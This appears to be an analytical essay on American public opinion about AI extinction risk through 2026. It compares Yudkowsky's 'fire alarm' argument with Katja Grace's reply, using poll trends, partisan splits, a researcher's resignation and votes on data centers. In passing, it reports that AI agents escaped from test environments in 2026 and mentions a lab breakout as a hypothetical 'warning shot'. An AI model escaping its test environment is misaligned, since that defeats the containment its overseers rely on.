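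Because of the AI effect, people can also explain away each achievement. Yudkowsky thinks they are sometimes right. He agrees, for example, that Deep Blue's victory taught us more about chess than about progress toward general intelligence. If people can honestly disagree about what each sign means, no sign will convince everybody at once.

He once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most of the panel agreed that human-level AI was very far off. After a silence, two gave tentative answers, one of which was emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from a worked-out view of how the field would progress.

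Yudkowsky was writing mainly about when researchers would admit that human-level AI was near, not about the public's fear of extinction. But his reasoning implies that members of the public who wait for an undeniable sign will wait too long.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms do not work this way even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store. All of them were in the restaurant, reportedly because diners did not want to leave before finishing or paying. When people do leave, it is often because someone in authority tells them to or they can't stand the noise.

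Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she thinks they still respond, only more slowly. For example, one person asks whether anyone can smell something, another sniffs and thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Concern about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering spread in roughly this way, from a few worried scientists to governments, and she knows of no single event that convinced everyone.

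She makes two more points that matter for what happened in 2026. First, a warning from a respected person, such as Stephen Hawking saying that AI is a problem, is more like a fire alarm than a technical advance is, because that person takes responsibility for judging the danger. Second, people find it easier to act when they have a reason that does not make them look scared. A man who would be ashamed to run from smoke can leave at once if his frail mother insists on going outside.

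### Accidents and habit

Other people expect an accident to change minds. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined an "AI Chernobyl", such as an AI virus attacking a nuclear power station. In June 2026 Kobe Yank-Jacobs told The Argument he worried that only a crisis would make voters care more about AI.

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, calls such an incident a "warning shot", and gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. It uses "fire alarm" for a milestone that everyone agrees is a sign of human-level AI, which might be an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 and escaped from test environments in 2026, but neither event settled the argument about how close or how dangerous advanced AI is.

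People may also get used to AI as it gradually advances, even if the risk is growing. Dana might have found a talking computer unsettling in 2023 but think of it as office equipment by 2026.

These predictions imply different patterns in the polls. If Yudkowsky's argument applies to the public, concern should stay roughly level whatever AI does. If Grace is right, concern should rise unevenly as evidence builds up. It should jump after a serious accident if it takes an accident to change minds, and fall gradually if familiarity makes people indifferent.

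### Concern about the end of humanity

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. It asked again in a one-day poll of 1,989 adults that November (YouGov (2023)) and twice in the first half of 2025 (YouGov (2025)). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey with the same wording, which appears to belong to the same series.

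| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten percentage points in about 20 months, although AI was improving quickly. By June 2025, concern had regained most of that loss. The 2023 figure may have been a temporary peak, because an open letter about "profound risks" had just been in the news. Concern may have fallen because people got used to AI or, more simply, because the news moved on. Neither explanation on its own accounts for the recovery in 2025.

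Liberals have since become more concerned than conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. In September 2026, YouGov reported that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

The 19-point rise among liberals is unlikely to be due to chance. If YouGov had interviewed about 300 liberals each time, sampling error would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand pairs of polls. The one-point fall among conservatives is too small to distinguish from sampling error. But YouGov did not necessarily interview the same people twice, and some Americans may have started or stopped calling themselves liberal. If worried moderates began calling themselves liberal between 2023 and 2026, liberals as a group would look more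 worried even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

### Concern about AI in general

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked the broader question of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The figures below are the percentages who were more concerned, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

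| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all the overall increase came between Pew's surveys of 12–18 December 2022 and 31 July–6 August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the first survey. In the following months, millions of people tried it and prominent researchers signed public warnings about extinction. If any event of the past five years worked like a fire alarm for the public, it was ChatGPT's release and the publicity around it. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but this cannot have caused an increase that came after the December 2022 survey.

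Over the next three years the overall figure barely moved, although AI went from making mistakes in school mathematics to matching the best young mathematicians in the world. Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect this. But since 2023, the share who are more concerned than excited has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

Worry about jobs may explain part of the rise in concern among the young. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Pew's main question is about daily life, so it does not distinguish people who fear unemployment from those who fear extinction.

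Answers to other repeated poll questions have also levelled off. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was still about 47% the following spring. In Fox News polls, the share of people who trusted the federal government to regulate AI properly was 39% in 2023 and 36% in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

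Quinnipiac University reported that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September 2026, despite major AI news in those months. This suggests that people can hear a great deal about human extinction without changing their view of how AI will affect their own daily lives.

### Autumn 2026 in order

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) describes him as a 27-year-old who had spent three years on the early training of models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was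 correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Politicians also voiced concern. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen as saying that "we need to pump the brakes" until there are rules to prevent grave harm.

| Date in 2026 | Event or poll |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Quinnipiac publishes its spring poll |
| 22–28 June | Pew interviews 3,488 adults |
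| 8 September | Coxon resigns; OpenAI publishes its Navier–Stokes solution |
| 9 September | News outlets report Hubinger's reply |
| 13–15 September | Politico's pollsters interview 2,064 adults |
| 16 September | Common Dreams reports Van Hollen's call for a slowdown |
| 18 September | CBS News publishes its poll |
| 18–21 September | YouGov interviews Americans for The Economist |
| 30 September | Quinnipiac publishes its autumn poll |
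| 3 November | Voters in 10 states decide on local data center measures |

Pew finished its interviews before Coxon resigned, so they cannot show whether the resignation changed opinion. The Politico interviews came afterwards, but there is no earlier figure for the same question, so some or all of the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk in mid-September may already have thought so in August.

YouGov's summary of the split between liberals and conservatives gives no interview dates, so it doesn't show whether liberals became more worried before or after 8 September. Of the questions here, only Quinnipiac's question about daily life was asked both before and after the resignation, and the answers hardly changed. But that question is a poor test of Coxon's influence, because he was warning about superintelligence, not daily life.

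YouGov titled its report on the interviews of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry, after a week of warnings. If the warnings raised concern in both countries, American party politics cannot be the whole explanation. But the British headline is about AI's impact in general, and worry about that was already rising among Americans in 2025.

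### Democrats and Republicans

The gap between the parties had opened before Coxon resigned. It depends on the question, as the table shows.

| Date | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% |
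| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The first row is from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* and the second from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. YouGov also asked about the pace of AI and about very serious risks. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether AI was risky for society and concluded that AI was still a relatively nonpartisan issue.

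Wisconsin's conclusion and YouGov's figures are compatible. Even mildly concerned people would say that AI is at least somewhat risky, and when about 85% of all respondents say so, there is little room for a gap between the parties. The parties mostly agree that there is some risk but disagree about how serious it is.

The partisan disagreement seems to be recent. In Travis M.'s October 2025 survey of 403 Americans, published by Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though a sample that small could have missed a modest gap. Two months earlier, Republicans had been slightly more likely than Democrats to name AI as a likely cause of extinction.

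### What could have caused the changes

Liberals and conservatives saw the same advances in AI, so those advances alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. The flat figure for conservatives does not show that the advances had no effect on them, because party politics could have offset that effect. For example, events both groups saw might have raised concern by 9 points, while party politics raised it by another 10 among liberals and lowered it by 10 among conservatives. Concern would then rise by 19 points among liberals and fall by 1 among conservatives, matching the changes YouGov found.

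Progress in AI can change people's minds only if they notice it, and many had not. In spring 2026 YouGov asked Americans to compare AI with professionals at various kinds of work. Only 26% thought AI was better at scientific research, while 39% thought it was worse. When asked about a decade from now, 28% expected it to be better and 33% expected it to be worse. For creating software, 34% thought AI was already better, and only 37% thought it would be better in ten years. People who expect AI to improve so little by 2036 have little reason to become more afraid of it as new models are released.

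Using AI could make people more or less worried about it. YouGov (2026) found that in February 2026, 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. People who used it at least weekly were more hopeful than others. In June 2025, 51% of them thought it would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers behind the Rutgers survey, said that use seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. A confident user might therefore stop worrying without having learned anything about the danger.

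But adults under 30 became much more worried in Pew's surveys, even though most of them say they use chatbots, which suggests that use doesn't generally make people indifferent. Similarly, in a poll about work by The Argument, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Perhaps people get used to having a chatbot write their emails, but stay worried if it threatens their job.

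Warnings from insiders are a more plausible cause of what happened in September. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still working for the company. Grace describes a respected person taking responsibility for calling something dangerous, and both of them did this. Their exchange may also have made alarm less embarrassing for others.

Landymore links the Politico result to warnings from the heads of AI companies. That explanation is harder to believe because 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those leaders. Some people may have believed the warnings anyway, or decided that untrustworthy people with powerful technology are dangerous. Most people learn of such warnings through the news, so none of these polls can separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of how much journalists covered them.

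Party politics is the best explanation for the split, though the evidence is indirect. People often take their opinion of an unfamiliar issue from politicians they trust, and Van Hollen is a Democrat. Democrats may also have trusted the government less to restrain AI companies because a Republican was president. Pew found in June 2025 that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI but differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it. A liberal and a conservative could therefore agree about what AI can do but disagree about whether the people in charge are competent.

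Another possibility is that liberals came to dislike AI for environmental reasons. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a 2025 poll in which 37% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans thought AI would do more to hurt than help the environment. People who dislike a technology for one reason tend to think it riskier in other ways too, so a liberal angry about power stations might also express more worry about extinction. Pollsters could test this by asking the same people about both subjects several times and checking which worry came first.

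### Votes against data centers

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, large buildings full of computers. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centers won almost everywhere. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

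Unlike poll answers, these votes had legal consequences. But the opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, not human extinction. Polls had already suggested that such concerns mattered. In a February 2026 poll reported by RealClearPolling, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

Grace's point about face-saving reasons may apply here. A man who is privately afraid of AI might find it easier to complain about his electricity bill at a town meeting than to say that a machine could kill his family, so fear of extinction could have produced some votes without anyone mentioning it. There is no evidence that it did, and the stated reasons are enough to explain the votes, since even a person who expects AI to cure cancer could oppose a noisy building that uses the town's water.

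Researchers could test whether fear of extinction affects how people vote by surveying voters in towns with a measure on the ballot. If people who feared extinction were more likely to vote for restrictions than neighbours who had the same bills, supported the same party and lived the same distance from the site, the fear probably played some part.

The votes are also weak evidence of people's priorities, because those already voting did not have to rank data centers above healthcare to answer one more ballot question. National polls are better evidence of support for slowing AI itself, since a local ban does not slow or stop AI development if the company builds in the next county. CBS News reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until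 someone could evaluate their safety.

### How the predictions have fared

Yudkowsky was right that technical milestones would not settle the argument. AI won at the mathematics olympiad and solved a Millennium Prize Problem, yet answers to most of the repeated poll questions changed little or changed among only part of the public. He looks less right that embarrassment would keep people from voicing concern. By September 2026 a senator and a senior employee of an AI company could both express alarm in public, and most Americans told pollsters that they shared some of it. He could answer that he expected open concern to become acceptable shortly before human-level AI arrived. That may turn out to be true, but nobody knows how close human-level AI is, so his prediction is hard to refute.

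Grace's account fits the events of autumn better, because alarm spread from insiders to journalists and politicians without a single undeniable sign. But she expected concern to rise without falling back, and YouGov's extinction figure fell for more than a year and a half before it recovered. She also did not predict that liberals and conservatives would respond so differently.

The prediction about accidents has not really been tested. AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, but these incidents killed nobody, and most people in the Engagious focus groups that summer had never heard of the one they were told about. An accident can change people's minds only if they hear about it. The idea that people become indifferent to the risk as AI becomes familiar fits the fall in concern about extinction in 2023 and 2024. It also fits the opinions of people aged 50 to 64, but not those of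 young people.

Surveys have repeated too few questions to show which of these accounts is right. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare. The two recurring YouGov surveys it tracks cover workers' fear of automation and whether robots will surpass human intelligence, and both appear only twice a year.

The most useful single series would be YouGov's extinction question, asked of the same few thousand people every month in exactly the same words. YouGov would also need to record each person's party and use of AI, and occasionally ask a fresh sample, because answering the question every month may make people think about it more than others do. If some respondents moved from "not very concerned" to "somewhat concerned" in the week of an accident, researchers could see whether they were still concerned six months later, whether Republicans had moved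 too, and whether daily AI users had moved less.
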